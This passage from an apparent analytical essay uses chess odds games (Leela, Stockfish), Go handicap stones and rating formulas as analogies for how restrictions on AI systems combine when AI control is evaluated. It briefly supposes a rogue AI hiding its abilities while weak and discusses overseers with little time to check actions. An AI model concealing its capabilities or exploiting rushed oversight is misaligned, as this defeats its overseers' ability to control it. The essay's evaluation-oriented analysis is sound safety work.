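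Whether Hintze or Schröder is right about the direction matters in practice. Suppose an evaluator starts with a full-strength engine and measures how much weaker it plays without a knight, then how much weaker it plays with less computation. If Hintze is right, removing the knight weakens the engine more when its search is shallow, so the two restrictions are superadditive. If removing the knight weakens it less when its search is shallow, as Schröder's matches suggest, the restrictions are subadditive and the sum of the two effects overstates the margin. Among people who play against Leela Chess Zero, another engine, stronger players also seem to benefit more from an extra piece.

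Both could be right, because the answer depends on the opponent. Hintze's shallow versions get their ratings mostly from games against versions of similar strength. A shallow Stockfish also differs from a weak human because it still evaluates positions with the full engine's scoring function, so it may value an extra rook accurately. In AI safety, the opponent usually stays the same when the developer restricts the system. Hintze's data include games of that kind, such as a depth-5 version without a knight against a full-strength depth-20 version, but the 400-point limit excludes most of them from the ratings.

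### Nominal settings and measured strength

Hintze's converted scale can be no more accurate than the strength settings it is based on. Joost VandeVondele added these settings in 2019, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019) preserves his notes. In a test tournament with 60 seconds per player plus 0.6 seconds per move, the settings' measured ratings matched their labels within the margins of error. The 2380 setting, for instance, measured 2366. But VandeVondele fixed the scale by assuming that one other engine had a rating of 2000, and he called this link to outside ratings "a bit weak". A second engine finished 200 points above that one, although the public list put them 300 apart.

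The labels can be further off under other conditions. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, had AI coding agents write chess engines in 17 programming languages and needed a reliable way to rate them. When they checked Stockfish 18 on their computer, the 2400 and 2600 settings played at about 2050 and 2150, a gap of about 100 points instead of 200. For their final ratings, they chose five reference opponents instead of these settings. Two of those opponents already had independent ratings.

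The coding agents had often relied on the labels to rate their own engines. Most of their estimates were too high, one by 1,078 points. Acher and Jézéquel attribute the errors to the unreliable settings, very short time limits and too few games. They also had Hintze's problem with one-sided results. One Stockfish setting was first rated 5952 because it had played only one opponent and the score was one-sided. Its rating fell to 2262 after games against more opponents.

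Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, found a failure that relabelling cannot fix. They played three settings of Stockfish 15.1 against each other with 10 milliseconds per move. They requested 1320 for the lowest setting, but it ran at 1350, the engine's minimum.

| Settings compared | Gap by label | Measured gap | Source |
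|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 and 2200 | 400 | about 300 | Acher and Jézéquel |
| 2400 and 2600 | 200 | about 100 | Acher and Jézéquel |
| 2000 and 2500 | 500 | 470 | Flick and colleagues |
| 1350 and 2000 | 650 | no finite estimate (200 wins in 200 games) | Flick and colleagues |
| 1350 and 2500 | 1,150 | 474 | Flick and colleagues |

The 2000 setting won 200 straight games against the lowest setting, which is hard to explain unless it was at least about 700 rating points stronger. Adding the 470-point gap between the 2000 and 2500 settings puts the 2500 setting almost 1,200 rating points above the lowest, so it should drop less than one game point in 400 games. It lost 18 games and drew 13. The 2500 setting therefore beats the 2000 setting but does worse against the weakest opponent. No single scale of strength can fit both results, because on any such scale the stronger player must do at least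 as well against every opponent.

The cause may be how Stockfish weakens its play. It adds a random bias when choosing among several candidate moves, so it sometimes picks a worse one. A longer game gives it more chances to pick a terrible move. Games between the top and bottom settings averaged 116 single moves, compared with 74 when the 2000 setting faced the bottom one, and the 18 lost games were longer still. Flick and colleagues suggest this explanation as one possibility but could not confirm it.

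The same setting also produced different results in different setups. At the lowest setting, 1.1% of games between equals ended in draws on the shared server the researchers used first, compared with 18.8% on a laptop running a separately written program with the same requested settings. The researchers could not tell whether the hardware or the program caused the difference. But a 10-millisecond limit allows more search on a faster processor, and in later experiments they limited the engine to 3,000 nodes per move instead.

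The study's main purpose was to find out whether the best opening move depends on the players' strength, which is also a question about an interaction. The 17,400 games gave no reliable evidence that it does, but there were only 290 games for each combination of opening and strength. In simulations where one opening differed from the rest by 12 percentage points at the highest setting, the overall test detected the interaction only 39% of the time.

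An evaluator who tests two restrictions faces the same difficulty. The loss from one restriction is the difference between two success rates, and the interaction is the difference between two of these losses. If the results are equally noisy, measuring the interaction as precisely as a single loss takes twice as many trials per set-up, with four set-ups instead of two.

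## Leela Chess Zero playing without a queen or a rook

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. Its developers have been adapting it to play with pieces missing since 2023. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) had a version of it play without its queen against a fixed opponent, and varied both the number of nodes it searched before each move and the search method. The tests cover every combination of node count and search method, so they show directly how the two interact.

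| Nodes per move | Win rate, standard search | Win rate, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

Search-contempt is Joshi's own method, which assumes that the opponent will make mistakes. More computation always helped the engine when it used this method, but with the standard search, more computation helped up to 800 nodes and then made the engine worse.

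### Why extra computation hurt

Both methods build a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. For each new position, Leela's neural network estimates who is winning and gives every legal move a prior probability P, which is roughly how promising the move looks at first sight. To decide where to add the next position, the standard search starts from the current position and walks down the tree. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

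Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average estimate of the positions reached through that move so far, and c is a constant. The second term favours promising moves that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as a move gets more visits, so in a long search the choice depends mainly on Q, and most visits go to the move with the best results.

The same rule chooses the opponent's replies, with Q counted from the opponent's side. The longer the search runs, the closer those replies come to the best. Assuming good replies is sensible in a game between equals, but a player who is a queen down loses to them whatever it does.

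Suppose Leela can either play a solid move, with an expected score of 10%, or set a trap. The trap gives Leela 80% if the opponent plays the obvious reply and 5% if the opponent finds a reply that is hard to see. With a short search, Leela doesn't find the hard reply, so it sets the trap. A long search finds that reply and spends nearly all further visits on it. The estimate for the trap falls towards 5%, so Leela plays the solid move and probably loses. But if the human opponent would have found the hard reply only one time in four, the trap's expected score was about 61%.

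Search-contempt changes how the search chooses the opponent's replies. It follows the standard rule until a position has had a set number of visits. Then it freezes the counts and picks every later reply at random, in proportion to them:

chance of a reply = its frozen visits / the visit limit

If the limit is 28 and the obvious reply got 24 of those visits, that reply keeps getting 86% of visits however long the search runs, and the trap's estimate settles near 69%. Leela's own moves still get the full search, so the extra computation goes into finding better ways to exploit the opponent's mistakes. In *Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero*, the notes that accompany Joshi's code, amjshl gives 28 as a setting for queen odds. amjshl suggests thinking of the limit as the number of nodes the opponent searches, so a stronger opponent calls for a higher limit.

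People who ran the odds-playing bots already knew that more search could make Leela play worse. In *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots* (2025), grandmaster Kaufman explains that this happened because deeper search found too many good moves for Leela's opponent. The developers had therefore capped the standard search at about 800 nodes for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) announced a knight-odds match in which Benjamin would have an hour plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela would play almost instantly because of its cap.

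These caps imply that computation also interacts with which piece is missing. If each cap is near the best setting, increasing the search from 800 to 10,000 nodes helps the engine when it plays without a rook but harms it when it plays without a queen.

### Adding up the losses

Joshi doesn't say whether draws count towards the win rates. If we treat the win rates as scores, they convert to the following Elo ratings relative to the opponent.

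| Nodes per move | Standard search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −206 | −94 |
| 800 | −106 | +55 |
| 20,000 | −187 | +260 |

Removing search-contempt from the strongest version lowers its rating by 447 Elo points, and limiting its search to 100 nodes lowers it by 355. Together, the two restrictions lower it by 466 points, 336 less than the sum of 802, so they are subadditive. An evaluator who added the separate losses would expect the doubly restricted engine to score about 4%, but it scores 23%. In percentage points, the separate losses are 56 and 45, which add up to more than the strongest version's entire score of 82%, while the combined loss is 58. Adding the separate losses therefore overestimates the combined loss on both scales.

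From the weakest version, raising the limit to 20,000 nodes gains 19 points, adding search-contempt gains 111, and doing both gains 466. Computation and search-contempt are therefore complements. Before Joshi developed search-contempt, an evaluator could have given this engine 200 times as much computation and found that it hardly mattered. With this better search method, the same increase was worth 355 points.

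The strongest version loses 206 points when it is cut from 20,000 nodes to 800, and 447 when search-contempt is removed. If these losses added up, the two changes together would lose 653 points. The combined loss is 366, less than the loss from removing search-contempt alone. This is a crossover interaction, because the same cut in computation weakens the engine with search-contempt but strengthens it by 82 points without it. A developer who removed search-contempt and then limited the engine to 800 nodes, hoping for extra safety, would have made it stronger with the second step.

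The reversal depends on the difference between 35.25% and 25.40%, and Joshi does not report the number of games. With 100 games per set-up, the difference would be about 1.5 standard errors, and it would take about 170 games per set-up to reach two. The table may also count only wins, in which case the 20,000-node version would match the 800-node version's score if it drew about 20 percentage points more of its games. That is possible, since a search that assumes good replies could choose lines that lead to draws. Still, the developers had been capping the search for the same reason, so the reversal is probably real even if its size is uncertain.

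It is less certain that search-contempt benefits from extra computation indefinitely, as Joshi claims in the notes. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a thread Kaufman started in December 2025, another developer, Kolby Mcgowan, writes that the search "eventually refutes itself" and stops trying tricks. By then the developers had changed the method so that some visits to the opponent's replies still follow the standard rule, which prevents most of the blunders that a low limit causes.

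The sizes may not hold against other opponents either. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 points for the whole family of odds bots against humans online. In the table, search-contempt gains 160 points at 800 nodes, but the best search-contempt version is 366 points above the best standard version. *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* (Kaufman, 2025) describes a worse mismatch. The team gave the queen-odds bot a new network because that network had done well against other engines, but weak players who had never beaten the old bot began to win. The team went back to the old network and couldn't explain the failure. One regular opponent had noticed that the new version exchanged pieces much more readily.

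### Learning to play with pieces missing

Before search-contempt, the developers used a simpler setting called contempt. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes how it works. The user enters the rating gap between Leela and its opponent, and the engine adjusts its estimated chances of a win, draw or loss. In the developers' tests, Leela still played reasonably without a rook and a knight, but poorly without its bishops.

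*The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that the ordinary networks got worse quickly as more pieces were removed. When the bishops were gone, the network seemed to evaluate positions as if they were still there. This suggests that removing several pieces hurt those networks more than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, though the developers give no measurements.

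They then trained networks specially for odds. Kaufman and Mcgowan describe the process in the December 2025 thread: a Leela network plays without a piece against a network that imitates human players, and the new network learns from 100,000 to 500,000 such games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match in which a specialised network gave knight odds to the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. The best earlier record at that time limit belonged to another engine, Komodo Dragon, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters. The specialised network's score corresponds to a lead of 280 Elo points and Komodo Dragon's to a deficit of 120, but they faced different opponents.

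Leela Chess Zero's developers found that a specialised network improved play most clearly when several pieces were missing. Some of the extra loss from combining handicaps was therefore due to lack of practice, and training removed it. Similarly, an AI system that has only worked with all its tools may do badly when several are missing at once, but much better after some training without them.

The developers also published a rough additive scale for judging how hard each handicap is. It gives a queen 9 points, a rook 4.6, a knight 3 and a pair of bishops 7, with each point worth about 70 Elo. On this scale a queen is worth about 630 Elo, a rook 322 and a knight 210, close to Pav's estimated averages over human games of 650, 311 and 195.

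One comparison fits the scale badly. In "queen for knight" odds, Leela starts without its queen and the opponent without a knight. The only difference from full queen odds is the opponent's missing knight, which should be worth 210 Elo on the scale. The developers put the gap at over 400. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gives early ratings of about 2250 for queen for knight and 1800 for full queen odds in games of moderate length, a gap of 450. If the scale is right about a knight on its own, a knight matters about twice as much when the other side has no queen. But these gaps come from older versions of the bots than the scale does, so changes in the engine may explain part of the mismatch.

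### Rook odds in Jerusalem

Most of Leela's games against humans are fast online games that anyone can enter. In a stricter match on 29 November 2025, nineteen players met at a chess club in Jerusalem, each with 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and with prize money for wins and draws. Kaufman, who ran the engine on his home computers, reports the results in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*.

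Leela played 31 games without a rook, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. It scored 71% against opponents with an average rating of 2166, which gives a performance rating (the rating at which a player would be expected to get that score) of 2321. With so few games, the standard error is nearly 60 points.

Leela usually won by making the position so complicated that its opponent eventually overlooked something. Kaufman checked the games with Lichess's accuracy measure, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's. No player with an accuracy below 97% beat Leela, and some lost with 90% to 92%.

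There are several reasons to doubt the exact figure:

- Twelve of the 17 players who received rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old. Young players often improve faster than their ratings, so the field was probably stronger than 2166, and Leela's true performance higher.
- Players who won in the first round moved to knight odds in the second. This took the most successful players out of the remaining rook-odds games, which would make Leela's score at rook odds too high.
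- Leela moved at the speed of a fast online game throughout and played up to 12 games at once on one computer. The result is for a system that was also short of computation, not for a fully resourced one without a rook.

Leela's performance rating was 2417 against the titled players but only about 2210 in the other 14 games, so the missing rook seems to have hurt Leela less against the better players. Kaufman regards this pattern as normal. Leela is set to play as if every opponent were strong enough to score 50%, so it often allows an early draw, which weaker players accept and stronger ones decline. But in Jerusalem the titled players drew 5 of 17 games and the others 3 of 14, which doesn't fit this explanation. The difference in performance is also less than two standard errors, and some of the lower-rated players may have been underrated.

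### How much slow play costs Leela

Kaufman compared this result with 59 games of blitz, or fast chess, that Leela had played at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50. Most of the games allowed three minutes plus two seconds a move. Leela scored 75% and had a performance rating of 2909. The difference from the Jerusalem result is 588 points, which Kaufman rounds to 600.

Leela moved quickly in both settings, so the 600 points measure how much the humans gained from having time to think. Kaufman says the usual estimate for such a change in time limits is about 500 points, and concludes that odds widen the gap between fast and slow chess. If so, a missing rook weakens Leela by about 100 points more when its opponent has time to think.

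The evidence for those extra 100 points is weak. Sampling error alone gives the 588 a standard error of about 73, so it is only 1.2 standard errors above 500. The opponents also differed greatly, since one group was elite grandmasters playing online and the other was mostly young club players at real boards. If Leela does perform better against stronger players, as Kaufman believes, some of the difference comes from the opponents' strength rather than from time.

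The 500-point baseline is also uncertain. Leela Chess Zero's 2023 notes suggest adding 50 points for every doubling of thinking time. In a 60-move game, the blitz limit gives each player five minutes and the Jerusalem limit gives two hours, which is 24 times as long, or 4.6 doublings. That makes the baseline about 230 points. With this baseline, the missing rook would add about 360 points to the effect of slow play instead of 90.

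A later contest also suggests that time matters more than usual in odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to win a 30-game match at queen-for-knight odds. With three minutes per player and no extra time per move, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed one extra second per move, and Leela's performance rating fell by more than 100 points. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second added roughly 40% to a player's time, which under the rule of thumb should lower Leela's rating by only about 24 points. This comparison is also confounded, because most of the slower games came after the players had practised at the faster limit. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 at blitz, eventually won by 20 points to 14 after losing on his first day.

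The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that such fast games prove little, because humans make careless errors in them. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), the grandmaster Kaufman accepts that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower at long time limits. He prefers blitz because titled players are more willing to play it for small prizes and because cheating is easier to spot. Whittington's objection is a serious one for estimating what Leela can do against a careful defender. An AI system could likewise look much more dangerous against overseers who have seconds to check each action than against those who have hours.

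### Two pieces against one

After Jerusalem, Kaufman estimated the size of each handicap in units of the pawn in front of the king's bishop. He put a knight at 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 or slightly more and a queen at 8. He reports that Leela does much better without its queen than without both rooks, although by his estimates the two handicaps should be about equal.

Losing both rooks may weaken Leela by more than the sum of losing each one alone, because a remaining rook can do some of the missing one's work, such as controlling an open file. Training may also explain the result, since Leela had a network specially trained for queen odds and none for two-rook odds. Kaufman says the difference may change once a two-rook network exists. The comparison therefore can't show whether rooks are substitutes for each other.

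*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) compares single handicaps against the same player, grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. He lost a blitz match to Leela at knight odds by 14 to 2 and a later one at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5. He had expected the larger handicap to make more difference. Leela's lead was 338 Elo points at knight odds and 130 at rook odds, so giving up a rook instead of a knight reduced it by about 208. The matches, at 16 and 14 games, are too short to measure this difference precisely. Leela also ran on a faster graphics card in the second match, and Nakamura had the advantage of playing White in eight of its games.

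For slow games, Kaufman estimates that a fair opponent would be rated about 2600 at knight odds, 2400 at rook odds and perhaps 2000 at two-knight odds. Top engines are rated around 3550, so on these figures losing the first knight lowers the engine's effective rating by about 950 points and losing the second lowers it by about 600, which makes the two subadditive. The three estimates do fall on a straight line of 200 Elo per pawn unit, as they would if the effects were additive, but that line reaches only 3200 when no piece is missing.

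The gap is too uncertain to prove much. Engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines, so a rating of 3550 may not mean the same thing against humans. The estimate for two knights is based on even less evidence. Leela played five such games in Jerusalem, with a performance rating of 1743, and Kaufman raised his estimate to 2000 because three of the games were against underrated juniors.

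### A knight between masters and between children

Kaufman has also described how the value of a knight changes with the players' level. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal quotes Kaufman's estimates of when a game at knight odds is even.

| Stronger player's rating | Rating of an even opponent at knight odds | Value of the knight |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
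| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

Kaufman estimates that starting with an extra piece is worth around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, the title below grandmaster, but perhaps only 50 among average eight-year-olds. He explains that weak players often lose a whole piece by accident, so starting with an extra one has little effect on who wins.

These estimates come from long experience, not a controlled test. The first row is based on his own games with students, and he seems less sure of the rest. Even if every figure is off by a third, the additive model's assumption of a fixed loss for each restriction is badly wrong over this range.

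The estimates describe pairs of players who both get stronger. But a restricted AI system may improve while the people overseeing it stay the same. Kaufman's table can't show what happens in that case, because the loss could depend on either side's skill.

### An amateur against Stockfish

The article in which titotal quotes Kaufman describes an experiment titotal ran in response to Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience. Miles had likened humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details of the fight hardly matter because the superior player wins. titotal, an amateur who estimated his official rating at about 1100, wanted to know how many pieces Stockfish 14 would have to give up before he could beat it.

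| Stockfish starts without | titotal's result |
|---|---|
| A knight | Lost every game |
| A rook | About 20 losses before the first draw, and about 30 more games before a win |
| Two bishops | Two wins and two losses |
| A queen | Nine wins and one loss |

titotal's method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. With the usual values, a full set is worth 39 points and a set without the queen 30, so titotal started with 30% more material. After exchanging all the knights and bishops, the count would be 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, with fewer pieces left for Stockfish to set traps with.

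The results do not follow the usual piece values. Two bishops are nominally worth only one point more than a rook, yet titotal estimates a win rate of about 50% when Stockfish starts without two bishops and 2% when it starts without a rook, a difference of 676 Elo. titotal explains that a rook spends the opening shut in its corner, so its absence hardly weakens Stockfish at first. By the time titotal's extra rook could join the game, titotal had usually lost most of the advantage. Hintze's ranking is consistent with this, since losing a bishop and a pawn hurt Stockfish more than losing a rook. However, only four games were played with two bishops missing.

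titotal concludes from the queen-odds games that intelligence doesn't guarantee victory. For any task, there is some lack of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Humans who discovered a rogue AI early might have such an advantage, though titotal doesn't claim to know how large it would have to be. The real world has hidden information, new technology and the possibility of betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side. A reader also objected under the article that discovering the AI early is itself a contest of intelligence, and that a capable system would try not to reveal itself while it was weak.

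Another objection is that Stockfish was designed to find the best move against an opponent who also plays the best moves. Without a queen, every move loses against such an opponent, so Stockfish's search does little to favor the moves that are hardest for an amateur to answer. Its developers also had no reason to prepare it for such positions, while titotal could play ordinary chess. titotal still won easily after setting Stockfish to search deeper. This fits Joshi's table, in which extra computation did not overcome the handicap for an engine whose search assumed good replies.

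Leela's later results support this objection. By December 2024, according to Leela Chess Zero, the queen-odds bot was performing between 2000 and 2700 on Lichess, depending on the time limit. titotal's Lichess rating was 1600 in games of moderate length. A 1600 player should score about 9% against an opponent at 2000, whereas titotal scored 90% against Stockfish. That puts Leela nearly 800 Elo above Stockfish with the same piece missing, though the time limits were not the same. Leela also tries to avoid the exchanges that titotal relied on. Kaufman argues in his account of the Nakamura matches that this is the right policy against any opponent, because it is better to be behind 9 to 8 than 5 to 4.

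titotal's broader claim survives in a weaker form. Humans with enough skill and time still beat Leela at queen odds. Kaufman, who was 78 at the time, wrote in December 2025 that he generally lost to it at blitz but generally won when he had longer to think. A large enough handicap does beat a superhuman engine, but titotal's games put the necessary size far too low because they tested an engine that was bad at playing with a handicap. An evaluator makes the same mistake by measuring a restricted AI system before anyone has tried to adapt it to the restrictions.

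Odds chess may be less relevant to the main disagreements about AI control, the practice of confining and monitoring possibly untrustworthy AI systems while they do useful work. Leela's games could change the mind of someone who thinks that a material advantage always defeats intelligence. But many sceptics of AI control already accept that developers could probably keep a system of roughly human ability from escaping. They doubt that such a system, once confined, would solve the problem of making much more capable systems safe, and Leela's games provide no evidence about that.

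## Go stones and shogi pieces as calibrated handicaps

Handicaps are rare in serious chess, but Go players use them in perhaps half of all games, and teachers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, rely on them. Both games have tables that set the handicap by the difference in the players' ranks. Because the larger handicaps combine several stones or several missing pieces, the tables are also predictions about how handicaps add up, and players have had centuries to check them against results.

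### How Go handicaps work

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The stones never move, though a player can capture them by surrounding them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, and the margin is counted in points. Black moves first, which is worth about 7 points. In an even game, White therefore receives compensation called komi, which is 6.5 points in Japan and Korea and 7.5 in China, with the half point preventing ties.

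Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan. The usual handicap is one stone per rank of difference. When a 3 kyu plays a 7 kyu, the weaker player takes Black and starts with four stones on the board, and White moves first. If the players are one rank apart, Black gets no extra stone but moves first, and White gets no komi, or only the half point that breaks ties.

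That first step is worth half as much as the later ones. Suppose that moving first is worth exactly 7 points. If the board is empty and White is to move, Black is 7 points behind. If there is one black stone on the board and White is to move, the position is the same as after Black's opening move in an ordinary game, so Black is 7 points ahead. A stone is therefore worth 14 points, while dropping komi in an even game gives Black only 7. With two stones Black is 21 points ahead, and with three stones 35. For a handicap of H stones,

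Black's head start = 14 × (H − 0.5) points

The names of the handicaps thus overstate their size by half a stone, so adding them gives a slightly wrong total. Suppose the game is fair when A gives B three stones, and also when B gives C three stones. Each gap is 2.5 stones, so A is 5 stones stronger than C. The fair handicap between A and C is therefore halfway between five and six stones, while adding the names gives six.

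Japanese professionals used the same arithmetic on a finer scale before komi became standard in the twentieth century. Their nine ranks were only about a third of a stone apart, so they varied the handicap from game to game. A player one rank below the opponent took Black in two games out of three, and a player two ranks below always took Black. A player three ranks below took Black in two games and received two stones in the third. Averaged over three games, the head start was a sixth of a stone for one rank, a half for two and five sixths for three. Each rank after the first added exactly a third of a stone, bringing the head start to two and a half stones at eight ranks.

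### Why stones come close to adding up

Chess pieces differ from each other, and losing one changes what the others can do. Each handicap stone in Go is a free move much like the others, and its benefit is in points, which add up under the rules of the game. Players can also replace stones with points through reverse komi, a handicap that gives Black both the first move and bonus points.

Handicap stones also add up partly because White catches up gradually. Between players who avoid blunders, White recovers the deficit at a roughly constant rate, through many small errors by Black. A game lasts 250 to 300 moves, and White plays about 140 of them. To make up 14 points, White has to gain about a tenth of a point per move, and a player who gains twice as much per move can give twice as many stones.

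Smaller boards offer a check on this account. A game lasts about 95 to 120 moves on a 13 by 13 board and 40 to 50 on a 9 by 9 board, so White has less time to catch up and each stone should count for more ranks. Dividing the typical length of a full-size game by the typical lengths of these smaller games gives factors of about 2.6 and 6. Players estimate that a stone is worth 2.5 to 3 ranks on the 13 by 13 board and about 6 on the 9 by 9 board. The match is encouraging, but only some of these estimates come from tournament results, while others rest on the same reasoning about game length.

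Handicap stones add up partly by definition, because players chose the ranks to match the stones. But the match could hold for neighbouring ranks and fail for distant ones. Stones are also not perfectly interchangeable. The traditional placement puts the first four in the corners and the fifth in the centre, and there is no reason these should be worth exactly the same. Handicaps above nine stones tend to produce strange games, as the weaker player may not understand White's moves well. The Australian Go Association's *AGAGoR Ratings Overview* counts each stone as 100 rating points but ignores games on more than six stones.

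### What a rank is worth in log-odds

The formula in the European Go Federation's *EGF Official ratings system* makes it possible to convert ranks into chances of winning. Each rank spans 100 rating points, with 20 kyu at 100, 1 kyu at 2000, 1 dan at 2100 and 7 dan at 2700. Since 2021, the chance that a player rated r₁ beats a player rated r₂ in an even game has been

p = 1 / (1 + exp(β(r₂) − β(r₁))), with β(r) = −7 × ln(3300 − r)

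This is a Bradley-Terry model in which β is the player's strength. It simplifies to

odds of winning = ((3300 − r₂) / (3300 − r₁))⁷

For a 19 kyu against a 20 kyu, the odds are (3200 / 3100)⁷ = 1.25, so the stronger player should win 55.5% of games. For a 7 dan against a 6 dan, the odds are (700 / 600)⁷ = 2.94, and the stronger player should win 74.6%.

| Players one rank apart | Stronger player's chance | Gap in Elo |
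|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu and 19 kyu | 55.5% | 39 |
| 10 kyu and 9 kyu | 58.1% | 57 |
| 1 kyu and 1 dan | 63.7% | 97 |
| 3 dan and 4 dan | 67.6% | 128 |
| 6 dan and 7 dan | 74.6% | 187 |

A rank is worth one stone at every level, but its value in Elo increases almost fivefold from the bottom of the table to the top. If the rule of one stone per rank is right, nine stones produce a fair game between players 850 rating points apart, whatever their level. In even games, a 7 dan should beat an opponent 850 points lower 99.8% of the time, which is a gap of 1,073 Elo. A player 850 points above a 20 kyu should win only 90% of their even games, a gap of 375 Elo.

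The European Go Federation explains that stronger players play more consistently. Weak players make large, erratic mistakes that can easily outweigh the 14 points a stone might be worth. Suppose that a stone is always worth 14 points and that the final margin is the expected margin plus a random error with a logistic distribution. To reproduce the chances in the table, the error would need a standard deviation of about 114 points in a game between a 20 kyu and a 19 kyu, but only about 24 points between a 6 dan and a 7 dan. Stones could then be additive in points while their effect on the log-odds depended on the players' strength.

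So handicaps do not necessarily add up on a log-odds scale. Because Go has a score as well as a winner, players can measure handicaps in points, which works better than log-odds, at least for comparing different pairs of players. Where a task for an AI system allows partial progress, the amount of progress might serve as a similar scale, though an evaluator would still have to work out how progress translates into success.

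### Between a hopeless game and a fair one

In Go, giving the weaker player one stone for each rank of difference makes the game fair, but we can't infer from this rule how much each stone contributes.

Before 2021, the European Go Federation's formula reduced the rating gap by 100 × (H − 0.5) points, where H is the number of handicap stones. In the federation's example, a player rated 1850 takes five stones from a 4 dan rated 2400. The stones are worth 450 points, which reduces the gap from 550 to 100. Black, the weaker player, therefore counts as a player rated 2300 and has a 24.8% chance of winning under the old formula.

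Raising Black's rating is a convention, and lowering White's by the same amount would seem equally reasonable. The two conventions give different winning chances for the same game, because under the current formula a gap of 100 points favors the higher-rated player more when both players are strong than when both are weak.

| Stones | Black's chance if stones raise Black's rating | Black's chance if stones lower White's rating |
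|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 1 (no komi) | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 11.8% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 19.7% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 32.4% | 37.7% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% |

In the middle column, each stone handicaps White by more than the one before, from 90 Elo for the second stone to 128 for the sixth, so the stones are superadditive in log-odds. In the right-hand column, the handicap per stone falls from 122 Elo to 87, so they are subadditive. The total is 580 Elo in both columns.

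Records of even games and fair handicap games cannot be used to decide between the two, because the columns agree at the top and bottom. That would require win rates at two, three and four stones for the same kinds of players when their fair handicap is six. Such published figures seem to be rare, probably because few people want to play deliberately unfair games.

### How firm the winning chances are

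The win probabilities in these tables are less certain than the rule about stones. The old formula gave a 1 dan a 72% chance of beating a 1 kyu, equivalent to a lead of 165 Elo. The new formula gives 64%, or 97 Elo. The federation cut the log-odds value of a rank at this level by about 40%, but kept each rank at 100 rating points.

Other organisations' figures for the value of one rank also vary. The American Go Association's formula has given a 1 kyu an 83% chance of beating a 2 kyu, which is 278 Elo, while the new European formula gives 63%. When East Germany's Go commission adopted Elo ratings in 1989, it found that 100 points, or about a 64% chance of winning, best matched one rank. The fact that a 1 kyu in one country may be a 2 or 3 kyu in another wouldn't alone explain why one rank is worth so much more under one formula, since they all aim at about one stone per rank.

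Noise in the ratings, which Pav had to correct for in chess, could account for part of the disagreement. In the forum thread *New EGF algorithm implemented*, a participant estimates that ratings near 1 kyu have a standard deviation of 40 points around the true value, so about 30% of these players are off by more than 40 points. The participant also lists groups whose ratings can be inaccurate, including players from regions where ratings run high or low, players who improve online between tournaments, and players who return after years with an outdated rating.

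With 40 points of noise in each rating, the noise in the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of about 57 points, close to the 58 that Pav assumed. Pav's correction raised the coefficient on the rating gap by about 18%. The same percentage increase here would raise the value of a rank near 1 dan from 97 Elo to about 114, still far below the old formula's 165. The forum participant doesn't know whether the effect is large enough to matter.

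### Players stronger than any human

As a player's rating approaches 3300 on the federation's curve, their chance of beating anyone rated lower approaches 100%. The scale provisionally places professionals of the highest rank, 9 dan, at 2940, so a perfect player would be at most 3.6 ranks above them and could give them only about four stones.

The lead in Elo, however, has no limit. A player rated 3200 would be 2.6 ranks above a 9 dan professional, or 1,558 Elo. A player rated 3250 would be 3.1 ranks above, or 2,401 Elo. The extra half-stone adds 843 Elo, as does every further halving of the distance to 3300.

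The federation designed the curve for human players, so 3300 is not a measurement of perfect play. But the curve's shape makes sense, because White can only recover the points that Black gives away, and a strong professional gives away a limited number in one game. There is no such limit on how rarely a program can lose an even game. Go programs that professionals cannot beat in even games may therefore be only a few stones ahead of them. Matches in which the same professionals received two, three and four stones against one program would test this, but Elo ratings from games between programs would not.

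If the same is true elsewhere, cancelling a huge lead in success rate may not take a huge handicap. The queen-odds games suggest that the handicap needed can also be underestimated, since Leela kept winning with one that had been decisive against Stockfish. Such surprises are less likely in Go because handicap stones don't take away anything White must practise playing without, although White does have to learn to play from behind.

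### Shogi, where captured pieces change sides

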